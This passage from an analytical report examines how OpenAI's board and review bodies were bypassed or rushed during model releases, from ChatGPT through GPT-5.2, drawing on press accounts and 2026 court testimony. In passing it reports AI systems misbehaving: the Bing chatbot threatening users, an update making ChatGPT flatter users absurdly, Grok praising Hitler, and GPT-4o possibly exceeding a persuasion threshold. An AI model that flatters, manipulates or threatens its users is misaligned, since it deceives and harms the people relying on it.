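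Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, gave a fuller reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they argued that GPT-3.5 had been out for eight months before ChatGPT, that ChatGPT was only a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success. They also cited an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that safety concerns did not make it necessary to replace Altman. That conclusion does not settle whether he told the directors about ChatGPT. Taylor and Summers's arguments about the release would explain why nobody told the directors.

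The point about foresight is strong, and the staff's own guesses support it. If the people who built ChatGPT expected 50,000 users, it is hard to blame them for not treating it as a historic event. A board should not hear about every product, either. Even David Schizer, a non-profit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the court that a board oversees an organisation's officers and does not manage the organisation, according to Piedmont Exedra.

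Directors still need to know roughly what the officers are doing in order to oversee them. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Telling directors about a release also takes much less time than asking them to approve it. Altman could have sent the outside directors a short email in the two weeks before the launch without delaying it.

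How unusual it was not to tell the board about ChatGPT also depends on what else directors usually heard about, and the public record shows little of that. The omission would be suspicious if executives regularly told directors about small research releases, but normal if the board mostly discussed budgets and contracts. Zilis testified that directors considered a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The two men disclosed the interest and did not vote. Organisations commonly have conflict-of-interest rules under which such a deal goes to the board whether or not anyone thinks it is important. OpenAI seems to have had no similar rule for releases in 2022, so whether the board heard about ChatGPT depended on an executive thinking it worth mentioning.

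Toner, for her part, offered ChatGPT as one example among several, which also included what Altman told the board about safety reviews of GPT-4.

### Why a sensible rule would have missed it

The highest bet on how many people ChatGPT would reach in its first week was 100,000. Suppose OpenAI had set a seemingly reasonable threshold for a company of a few hundred people, and told its staff in 2022 to inform the board of any release likely to reach 200,000 people in its first week. Staff would still have released ChatGPT without telling the board, and they would have followed the rule.

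The phrase "low-key research preview" would have had the same effect on a vaguer rule about "important" releases. It was an honest warning to users that ChatGPT was unfinished, and Agarwal told Heaven that the company hoped to use the public's feedback to fix some of its flaws. But the phrase also signalled to colleagues what kind of decision this was, as the product manager's talk of a trade fair did at Larch. A research preview sounds like something researchers can handle without the lawyers, the safety staff or the board.

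Using the phrase as a reason for not telling anyone also creates a tension. A company that releases a system to learn what people will do with it is admitting that it doesn't know. Leike may well be right that the real problems are hard to foresee before release, but then the company can't easily be confident that a release is too minor for the board.

A better rule would be based on what could happen as well as what will probably happen. If The Verge's account is right, at least one person at OpenAI thought of a million users, so a rule based on the highest figure anyone considered possible would have required telling the board about ChatGPT. The rule could instead rely on facts that need no forecast. Everyone on the team knew that OpenAI was about to offer a general-purpose chatbot free to the public, and that it had never done so before. A rule that the board must be told about the first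 release of any new kind would have covered ChatGPT even if every employee had expected it to fail. The board would also have received some unimportant emails about releases that did fail, but that seems a minor drawback.

### Scrutiny by the executives and by the board

The executives and the outside directors do very differently on the four tests of senior scrutiny, so the table takes them separately.

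| Test | Executives | Outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| Knew beforehand | Yes | No, according to Toner and Zilis |
| Saw the safety evidence | Unclear | No, if they did not know of the release |
| Had time and power to change the outcome | Power, yes; time, probably | Power, but no occasion to use it |
| Left a record of the reasons | None public from before the launch | No |

It is unclear from published accounts whether OpenAI's top executives saw the safety evidence. Schulman clearly had, but he was a founder leading research, and whether he counted as a top executive is debatable. Altman may have read the test results closely, or he may have heard from Schulman that ChatGPT was a bit safer than GPT-3.5. Altman had been considering the chatbot since at least the autumn, when he helped to shelve it, but much of the red teaming took place in the last two weeks before the release.

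Altman paid attention to the release and hurried it, so more attention from him would probably have changed little. The outside directors might have asked different questions, but they probably would not have stopped the launch, because they would have seen the same comparison with GPT-3.5 and heard the same low forecasts. The most likely benefit of telling them is that someone would have asked what OpenAI would do if the forecasts were wrong.

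### Anthropic's choice about Claude

Anthropic had its own chatbot in 2022, the first version of Claude, and reportedly chose not to release it. Toner co-wrote a paper about this choice in October 2023, while she was still on OpenAI's board, and Hetzner reports that it infuriated Altman by portraying Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. According to the paper, Anthropic kept its technology off the market to avoid adding to the excitement about AI, and waited until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper describes the delay as a costly signal, an action that makes a promise more believable because carrying it out requires a sacrifice.

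Schulman and his colleagues asked whether ChatGPT's answers were worse than those of existing models, while Anthropic evidently asked how other companies would react. Anthropic's question was closer to the worry about a race in OpenAI's own Charter, and asking it didn't require predicting that ChatGPT would attract a million users. However, the Charter's worry was about the last stage of building AGI, and few people in 2022 thought they had reached it.

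The comparison with Anthropic shows that a company in a similar position could treat releasing a chatbot as a serious decision, but it does not show which of Anthropic's leaders made the decision or what they had read, so it is limited evidence about senior scrutiny. Anthropic's restraint also did little to prevent a race once ChatGPT was out. Google treated ChatGPT as a "code red" threat, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

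## How is the release date chosen, and what does a fixed date do to safety testing?

After Schulman chose 30 November 2022 as the release date, the team had about two weeks to test ChatGPT. OpenAI has since adopted a written testing policy and hired many more people, but some of its testers say that release dates still leave them too little time, which the company denies. Most of the evidence comes from staff who spoke to newspapers anonymously, so it is better evidence of how rushed they felt than of how the rush affected their tests.

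### How a date becomes fixed

A release date often begins as an estimate. A product manager asks when training should finish, how long the tests will take and whether there will be enough computers to serve users, and sets a tentative date. The date may then move to suit an outside event. Larch moved its date for a trade fair, and OpenAI staff say their company has moved dates for a rival's conference and a round of fundraising.

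A tentative release date becomes a commitment as other people act on it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, its testers booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company also invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. The day before the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic, a reference to the model's code name, "Garlic". Each step like this makes it more awkward to say that a model isn't safe to release, even though none of them is a decision about its safety.

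Almost anyone involved in a release can suggest its date, but far fewer people can change it. At OpenAI in 2024, the person to ask for a change was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had sometimes delayed launches when safety teams wanted more time, despite objections from the commercial teams, according to *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024).

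At Larch, the timing decision ended up with a product manager. In most of the OpenAI cases below, senior leaders reportedly chose the date themselves and left their staff to fit the testing in before it. Those staff then had to decide which tests to shorten and which results to leave unchecked, which are safety decisions even though they look like scheduling on a project plan.

### Two defaults

The effect of a late test result depends on whether a company launches unless somebody stops it or waits until somebody approves. Suppose Larch plans to finish training a second version of its assistant on 1 September, test it for 28 days, hold a review on 30 September and release it on 1 October. Training overruns by 18 days. Then a tester gets a result suggesting that the assistant misreads some pressure gauges, and repeating the test will take five days.

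| Date | Launch unless stopped | Hold until approved |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Training ends. Testers have 10 days left. | Training ends. Testers keep their 28 days. |
| 28 September | A tester gets the worrying result. | A tester gets the worrying result. |
| 30 September | The review hears that the result is unconfirmed. Nobody orders a stop. | Larch has moved the review to 18 October. |
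| 1 October | Larch releases the assistant. | Testing continues. |
| 3 October | The repeat confirms the fault. Customers have had the assistant for two days. | The repeat confirms the fault. Engineers start to fix it. |
| 10 October | Engineers send customers a fix. | Engineers finish the fix. Testers have a week to check it. |
| 19 October | Customers have had the assistant for 18 days, nine of them with the fault. | Larch releases the assistant. |

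Training was 18 days late in both columns. In the left column, the release date was fixed and testing was the last long job before it, so testing lost nearly two-thirds of its time without anyone at Larch deciding to cut it. In the right column, the release was postponed instead, and customers could see the delay.

Larch could have avoided the worst of this without waiting until 19 October. Suppose each day of delay costs it $10,000 and releasing a real fault costs $1 million. Waiting from 1 October until the repeat finished on 3 October would have cost $20,000, which is worth paying if there is more than a 2% chance that the fault is real. Under the first default, the release goes ahead whether or not anyone does this calculation.

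Holding a release until someone approves it has problems too. Many worrying results turn out to be false alarms, and a rival may win customers while Larch investigates. More tests can always be run, so a company with this policy needs to say in advance how much testing is enough. Holding by default also does little good if the person who must approve the release is the one who promised the date.

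### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI showed GPT-4o to the public on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to open its developer conference, Google I/O. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. Three people told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that safety staff felt pressured to speed up testing to meet it.

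The Post reported that the testers fit their evaluations into a single week, while one of Fortune's sources said nine days, with people working more than 20 hours a day. According to Beebom, The Wall Street Journal also reported nine days, and said the researchers had no time to double-check their results. These figures probably describe the same period, counted differently. One source told Fortune that safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, and she said the timing could not be changed. Murati was the chief technology officer, so if she couldn't move the date, hardly anyone but Altman could have.

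The tests were the first big trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then a few months old. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's three sources said.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account. The team saw in April that time would be tight. It rehearsed for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model arrived, and it warned the Safety Advisory Group, the company's safety review body, that the group would have little time to study the results. The team member called the timing "squeezed" but said a week had been enough to complete the tests. The company's spokesperson said that it "didn't cut corners", had held back some of the model's features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. Even the unhappy employees had mostly expected the model to pass.

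The team had also agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was clever because it made a bad result much easier to report, since the tester would be asking for a different model on the day, and the demonstration and the party could go ahead. But a fallback can only help with problems that testers find before the launch.

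According to one of Fortune's sources, a researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds. The safety team had judged the model safe on a preliminary assessment, with the testing not entirely finished or verified. OpenAI had rated the persuasion risk "medium", but the researcher thought it might be "high". Under OpenAI's rules at the time, only models with a score of "medium" or below could be deployed.

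OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. It may well be right about the tests, but according to Beebom's summary of the Journal's report, researchers were working on a fix after the release, which suggests that something needed fixing. The claim about safe use is weaker, because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to complain, so a lack of complaints is little evidence about persuasion.

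OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, almost three months after the launch. In it OpenAI rates persuasion as "borderline medium" and the three other kinds of risk as low. The late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it meant that outsiders couldn't question the rating when OpenAI released the model, whereas they could question Astra's at its release in 2026.

On paper, OpenAI had a "hold until approved" rule, because a model needed an acceptable score before release. If Fortune's source is right, a preliminary score was enough. Such a rule protects testing time only if it also specifies how complete the tests must be.

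### o1 and the investors

OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on 12 September 2024. One source told Kahn and colleagues that this time Altman himself pushed for a release almost as soon as training had ended, largely to show investors in a new funding round that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough. The source said they were overruled. Weeks after the release, the team that refines a model's answers after its main training was still working on o1, although OpenAI normally finishes this work before release.

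The public got only a less capable "preview" of o1 and a smaller version. OpenAI answered Fortune's questions with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who said that o1's release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". The statement, as Fortune reports it, does not address whether Altman overruled anybody. The tests may have been rigorous and the product still unfinished.

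That same month the Journal reported that Altman's promotional trips around the world had left him detached from daily operations, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. This is consistent with the story of a chief executive pressing for one particular launch, because a release date is easy to follow while travelling, whereas safety evidence takes hours to read. A leader with little time may therefore attend closely to when a model comes out and hardly at all to what the tests found.

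### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers of the new model, o3, had less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one person who was testing models at the time.

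However, six months was not an established practice, since ChatGPT had two weeks. Testers also learn from each model, and a team that already has its questions and equipment should need less time to test the next one.

OpenAI's main reply was that automation had made the tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Days later, OpenAI included the same approach in the new version of its Preparedness Framework, which combines automated tests with in-depth reviews so that testing can keep up with frequent updates (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

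How good a reply this is depends on how testers find problems. Suppose a team has a 3% chance each day of finding a particular dangerous ability. These are its chances of finding it in time:

| Testing time | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 9 days | 24% |
| 9 days, with automation that does five days' work in one | 75% |
| 60 days | 84% |
| 180 days | 99.6% |

So automation can make up for much of the lost time, though in this example the team would have to work 20 times as fast to do six months of testing in nine days. Automation helps most with questions that testers already know how to ask. A machine can put 10,000 known questions about poisons to a model overnight, but somebody first has to suspect that poisons are the problem. According to JikGuard, testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only two months into testing. If they needed that time to think of the right questions,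 faster computers would have helped less than the table suggests.

One complaint, which had little to do with speed, was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that it then kept developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true, but someone testing a checkpoint can't know what will change afterwards. A fixed release date also makes the practice tempting, because testers can start before the model is finished.

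The other complaint was about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialized data. Testers do this to find out what a determined person could get a model to do, for example in biology. These tests are slow and expensive because they need custom-made data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to running them, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only on older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard required the tests and that it was open about its methods.

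Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework (Fortune (2025)). Dropping a slow kind of test shortens the testing, but that reduction does not come from automation.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

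In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several measures. In early December Altman declared a "code red". He told teams to pause other work, including the video app Sora, and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, which cites the Journal's reporting. In his memo, he also told staff that a new reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests would come out the following week (Fortune (2025)).

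The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the planned release of this model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th in response to Google. Other articles covered the report, including iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025). OpenAI announced the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not the reason the model was coming out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that selected customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives also said they develop several models at once and had worked on this one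 for "many months".

Most of this does not contradict The Verge. A company can spend many months on a model and still release it two weeks early. The customers' trials show that the model worked, but firms such as Zoom and Shopify were testing it for their own purposes, not looking for dangerous abilities. Only Simo's remark about the week conflicts with The Verge's report, and nobody has published the earlier schedule that would settle it. Neither account gives the number of days that safety staff had, though Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

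OpenAI's leaders described the code red as a way to direct attention. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that the company had declared several before, for their "focusing effort" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that much of the point was to make the models improve faster, and promised an exciting series of releases (Fortune (2025)). This was senior attention at its most intense, and its stated purpose was a better product sooner. It helped the release along, according to Simo, and also moved the date, according to The Verge, but it did not give the testers more time in either account.

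### Did the dates harm the tests?

A test plan written before anyone chose the release date, along with a record of what staff cut from it and why, would be good evidence that the date harmed the testing. A danger discovered after release that the missing tests would probably have caught would be stronger evidence. Long hours and a bad mood don't show harm, because people can do good work in a horrible week. Showing that the date also affected the release decision would require some sign that the people deciding would have acted differently had they known about the danger.

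GPT-4o comes closest to a case where a fixed date made testers miss a serious danger. A member of OpenAI's own preparedness team conceded that the schedule had squeezed the tests, and one source said they were unfinished at launch. The only danger anyone has reported finding afterwards is the disputed one about persuasion. If OpenAI is right that the method behind that finding was flawed, its testers missed nothing important. Even then, they would ideally have had that argument before the launch, when a high rating could still have stopped it, but they reportedly had no time to double-check.

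There is good evidence, from eight people, that testing for o3 was shorter, but none of the reports identifies a danger that the shorter tests missed. There is no figure for GPT-5.2's testing time. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. His judgement deserves some weight because he worked there, but we can't tell from it which tests suffered.

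This lack of proof is not very reassuring, because a skipped test leaves no result. If a released model causes no harm, the company may have tested it well or been lucky. An outsider can't tell which without the original test plan, which the company could easily publish with its results.

The same accounts suggest that senior attention has more often brought OpenAI's releases forward than held them back. Altman pushed to release ChatGPT and reportedly GPT-4o and o1, and his code red at least helped speed up GPT-5.2. The press probably exaggerates the pattern, since staff who have just worked 20-hour days are more likely to call a reporter than staff whose launch quietly slipped by a month. Murati reportedly held back several products, including a search tool and ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, because she thought they weren't ready, and OpenAI let Astra slip by some weeks in 2026.

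## What happens when an executive says a review is not needed?

If an executive tells colleagues that a safety review body has already approved a release, or that its approval isn't needed, the body has nothing to examine. Former colleagues of Altman accuse him of making both kinds of statement in 2022 and 2023. In a third case, a test reportedly went ahead without the review, and Altman did not tell the directors. The testers of GPT-4o, by contrast, did get the model, though they had less time than they wanted.

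All three accounts concern the Deployment Safety Board, or DSB, a review body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies established its procedures in 2021, when no law required them, because they expected to need a thorough safety check before releases. They defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to go to the DSB for review before its first release or its use in a product.

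Staff at both companies first prepared detailed papers on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The papers covered attempts to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. The DSB reviewed several advanced models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then did its own review of each product that used the model, because it could add further safeguards there and measure whether they worked. So the DSB's approval let a model go forward but did not cover everything Microsoft might build with it.

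When Microsoft described the DSB, it did not name the members or explain how they reached a decision. This is a serious gap, because members who work for a chief executive may find it hard to refuse him.

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft in Beijing published a language model called WizardLM-2, and the company took it down because they had missed a required testing step. According to an employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft's policies required the DSB to approve any model before publication. (The employee's description makes the DSB sound like Microsoft's own body, so its role may have changed by then.) Microsoft evidently took the rule seriously, but the researchers had still been able to publish without the DSB's approval.

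### Three features of GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, apparently in December, within weeks of the ChatGPT release, OpenAI's directors discussed GPT-4, which was not yet public. Altman told them that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner reportedly asked for the papers and found that the DSB had approved only one.

This account comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed insiders for a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #12* both summarise her findings, and they agree on the numbers. According to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the directors false information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. That supports Hagey's account only a little, since Toner may have been one of her sources. The DSB's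 papers would be much better evidence.

Altman may have made an honest mistake. If the DSB had approved one feature and seemed happy with the other two, a busy chief executive could easily misremember that as three approvals. But either way, the directors would have been misinformed about the features for which they most needed a review.

Even if the statement had been true, it would not have counted as scrutiny by the directors, because they still would not have seen the safety evidence. They would at least have learned from Toner's request whether the approvals existed.

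### Microsoft's test in India

Meanwhile, Microsoft apparently tested a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, in India and Indonesia in November 2022, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. According to Hagey, the chatbot in India used GPT-4 and the DSB had not approved the test. If the dates are right, the test had probably begun before the directors heard about the three features.

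Altman did not tell the directors that the test had gone ahead without approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that he was "in attendance", presumably at a board meeting, and still did not share the information. So the directors must have found out from somebody else.

It is less clear who was responsible for the test itself. thezvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* blames him only for not telling the directors. In June 2023 the Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too early, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway (Lokmat Times). If so, OpenAI does not seem to have been eager to skip the review. But it could have warned Microsoft without telling its own directors, so the report does not answer the complaint about Altman's silence.

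Microsoft did not reveal at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Microsoft's paper for the summit listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the DSB, and described extensive testing before a limited preview of the Bing chatbot. This doesn't contradict Hagey's account, because the DSB could have reviewed GPT-4 between the test in India and the launch in February 2023.

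Microsoft could also have argued that a small trial is not a release. Companies run trials to find faults, and the rule's wording, which applied it before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", leaves some room for that argument. But members of the public were using the chatbot, and it behaved badly enough that some of them reported problems. After the launch it threatened users and told them about its consciousness. The trial had produced the kind of evidence a safety review needs, and a review beforehand might have made somebody responsible for reading it.

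### Murati and the legal department

The evidence for the third episode is the strongest because Murati described under oath something she had checked herself. In video testimony played in court in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

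Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports that Murati went to Jason Kwon, then head of the legal department, and confirmed that his account differed from Altman's. By her account, she sent the model to the DSB anyway.

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Hagey tells the same story about that model and adds that the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. A 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, contained screenshots showing tension between Altman and Kwon over GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB, according to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a blogger's summary. Sutskever confirmed in sworn testimony in October 2025 that he had sent the memo to the independent directors (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

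A sworn witness, a memo and a press account all support the claim, but Murati may be the original source for all three. She gave Sutskever the screenshots, and he did not check them with anyone else. thezvi suspects that she was also an important source for Hagey. The screenshots are still stronger evidence than a memory, because they show messages written before any lawsuit. Kwon is best placed to confirm or correct her account.

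Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, so she has some interest in how her old employer looks. But she presented her criticism as entirely about management. According to Khaleej Times, her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

Two people can give conflicting accounts without either of them lying. Suppose an executive asks a lawyer, "Does the law require us to send this model to the DSB?" The lawyer says no. The executive then tells a colleague, "Legal says it doesn't need to go to the DSB." When the colleague checks, the lawyer denies having said that, and both the executive and the lawyer believe they are being honest. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but the example shows why the exact words matter.

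The case also shows a problem with asking lawyers whether a review is needed. The DSB existed because two companies had agreed to it, but whether a model needed a review depended on its abilities. A lawyer can interpret the agreement, but the people who tested GPT-4 Turbo were better placed to know whether it had crossed a threshold. Legal clearance sounds final even when the lawyers haven't assessed the model's abilities.

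In court, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the harsher claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, Musk's governance expert, said that if this were true, a board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe (Local News Matters). But if Murati sent the model to the DSB, Molo is wrong that it was released without a review, unless the review came after the release.

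Schizer's point holds even without that half. Directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a company, and a false statement about a review gives them reason to doubt the rest. McCauley testified that this had happened: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner against Altman in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the court that he did not think he had misled people in business. This general denial does not explain what he told Murati or what Kwon had told him.

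### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

OpenAI can point to a 2024 investigation by the law firm WilmerHale in Altman's favour. It found that the earlier directors had not dismissed him out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. OpenAI can also point to Taylor and Summers's reply to Toner, in which they said they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact.

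This finding is about the directors' reasons and is compatible with everything Toner and Murati have said. A director could think GPT-4 was perfectly safe and still want to replace a chief executive who had misreported its approvals. Even thezvi, who believes Altman deserved dismissal, rejects the idea that the dismissal was about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and that summary leaves open whether Altman's statements about the DSB were true.

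The second outcome is the jury's verdict for Altman and OpenAI, which Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk had wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. One of the defence's main arguments was that nothing showed Musk had attached conditions to his donations (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). A juror who accepted that argument could have voted against Musk while believing all of Murati's testimony.

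### Whoever sorts the cases controls the review

The DSB had the formal authority to approve a model, but someone else had to decide whether GPT-4 Turbo might have crossed a threshold, or whether a trial in India counted as a deployment. Whoever made those decisions had much of the real authority, because they could prevent a review instead of having to overrule its result.

Preventing a review is also far easier to defend than overruling one. An executive who releases a model after the DSB has refused it must explain why he knows better, and his colleagues will remember the refusal. If he says instead that the model never needed to go to the DSB, he seems to be talking about paperwork, and no one can challenge him with a finding because no one has examined the model.

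Suppose a company makes 50 releases a year, ten of them dangerous, and its review body catches 90% of the dangerous releases it sees. An executive then exempts ten releases from review. About two of those will be dangerous if he picks them at random, but perhaps six will be if he picks the ones the review body would be most likely to argue about.

| Exempted releases | Dangerous releases reviewed | Dangerous releases caught | Dangerous releases that go out |
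|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten at random | 8 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Ten contentious ones | 4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because an executive has little reason to exempt a release that would pass quickly. In every row, the review body still catches 90% of the dangerous releases it reviews, so anyone who judged it by its own record would think it was working as well as ever.

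Companies need some exemptions for minor releases, which is presumably why the DSB had thresholds. thezvi, a critic of Altman, calls the decision not to send GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB "not crazy". He objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion.

The reviewers are probably the best people to grant an exemption. They could read a one-page description of each release and decide in a few minutes that most don't need a review. They might then claim too many cases, since people tend to overrate the importance of their own work. The chief executive could keep the right to take a case away from them, as long as she gave her reasons in writing. She would still have the final say, and there would be a record of when she used it.

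### Two cheap checks

Toner asked for the document, and Murati asked Kwon, whose opinion Altman had cited. Neither check can have taken long. Both worked because the statements were specific enough to check, unlike a general assurance such as "we take safety very seriously". Toner could see whether the DSB's papers recorded three approvals, and Kwon could say whether he had given the advice.

Both checks depended heavily on who happened to hear the statement. Toner was an AI policy researcher and knew what sort of papers should exist. Murati oversaw the engineering, research, product and safety teams and was the main contact for the partnership with Microsoft, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. She could question the head lawyer as an equal and send the model to the DSB herself. A product manager two levels down would have had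 to ask the company's top lawyer whether the chief executive was telling the truth, and most people in that position would go ahead with the launch instead.

Neither check would have uncovered the test in India, because Altman had told the directors nothing about it that they could verify. Finding an omission takes a routine comparison. OpenAI could have given its directors a list of every model in use outside the company, with the date of the DSB's approval beside each one. The directors would have seen the missing date for the Indian test and asked about it, even if they had no prior suspicions.

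Toner's discovery also does not seem to have changed how OpenAI reported approvals. If Murati is right, Altman made another untrue statement about the DSB the following year. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the directors dismissed Altman (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). When Sutskever wrote his memo, he kept it from Altman because he feared what would happen if Altman found out about the discussions.

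The directors relied so much on one person that their evidence was hard to use. According to thezvi, they felt unable to reveal that much of their information came from Murati. When they asked her to replace Altman, they did not even tell her why they had dismissed him. The staff had heard little about the reasons and mostly backed Altman, who returned within days.

A simple rule would have made it easier for Toner and Murati to question what they were told. Anyone who tells the directors that the DSB has approved a feature would have to attach the approval, and anyone who says that the lawyers have exempted a model would have to attach a signed note and send the DSB a copy. Asking for a missing attachment is much less awkward than questioning the chief executive's honesty. Someone would still have to refuse to release the model until the document arrived, and nobody did that for WizardLM-2.

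## Why can an update to a released model escape senior review?

Murati testified that Altman cited a legal opinion as the reason GPT-4 Turbo could skip the Deployment Safety Board. Most updates skip senior review without such a justification, because companies treat them as routine and leave them to engineers and product managers. In April 2025, an update that OpenAI had expected to be subtle made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly. In July, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after changes to its instructions.

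### How companies grade a change

Staff can change a released system in roughly four ways. The last column of this table is partly guesswork, because companies disclose little about who approves which changes.

| Kind of change | What staff alter | Who probably approves it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The whole trained program | An executive, after a safety review body has given its view |
| Retrained version | The weights of an existing model | Product and research managers |
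| Changed instructions | The text a model receives before every conversation, known as the system prompt | Engineers |
| New feature | What the model can do or reach, such as a memory of past chats | Product managers, with a safety review if the feature looks risky |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT at the time. Every candidate went through automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The company tested only "potentially frontier" models for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and published safety reports only for "big new launches". The description doesn't mention an executive or a safety review body at any step.

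Companies have decent reasons to leave smaller changes to operational staff. Such changes are frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each combining many minor adjustments. An updated model also mostly resembles one the company has already approved, and staff can usually restore the old version if something goes wrong. But a small alteration can change how a model responds to everyone who uses it, and in those cases its resemblance to the approved version is a poor guide to whether it needs senior review.

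### The flattering update to GPT-4o

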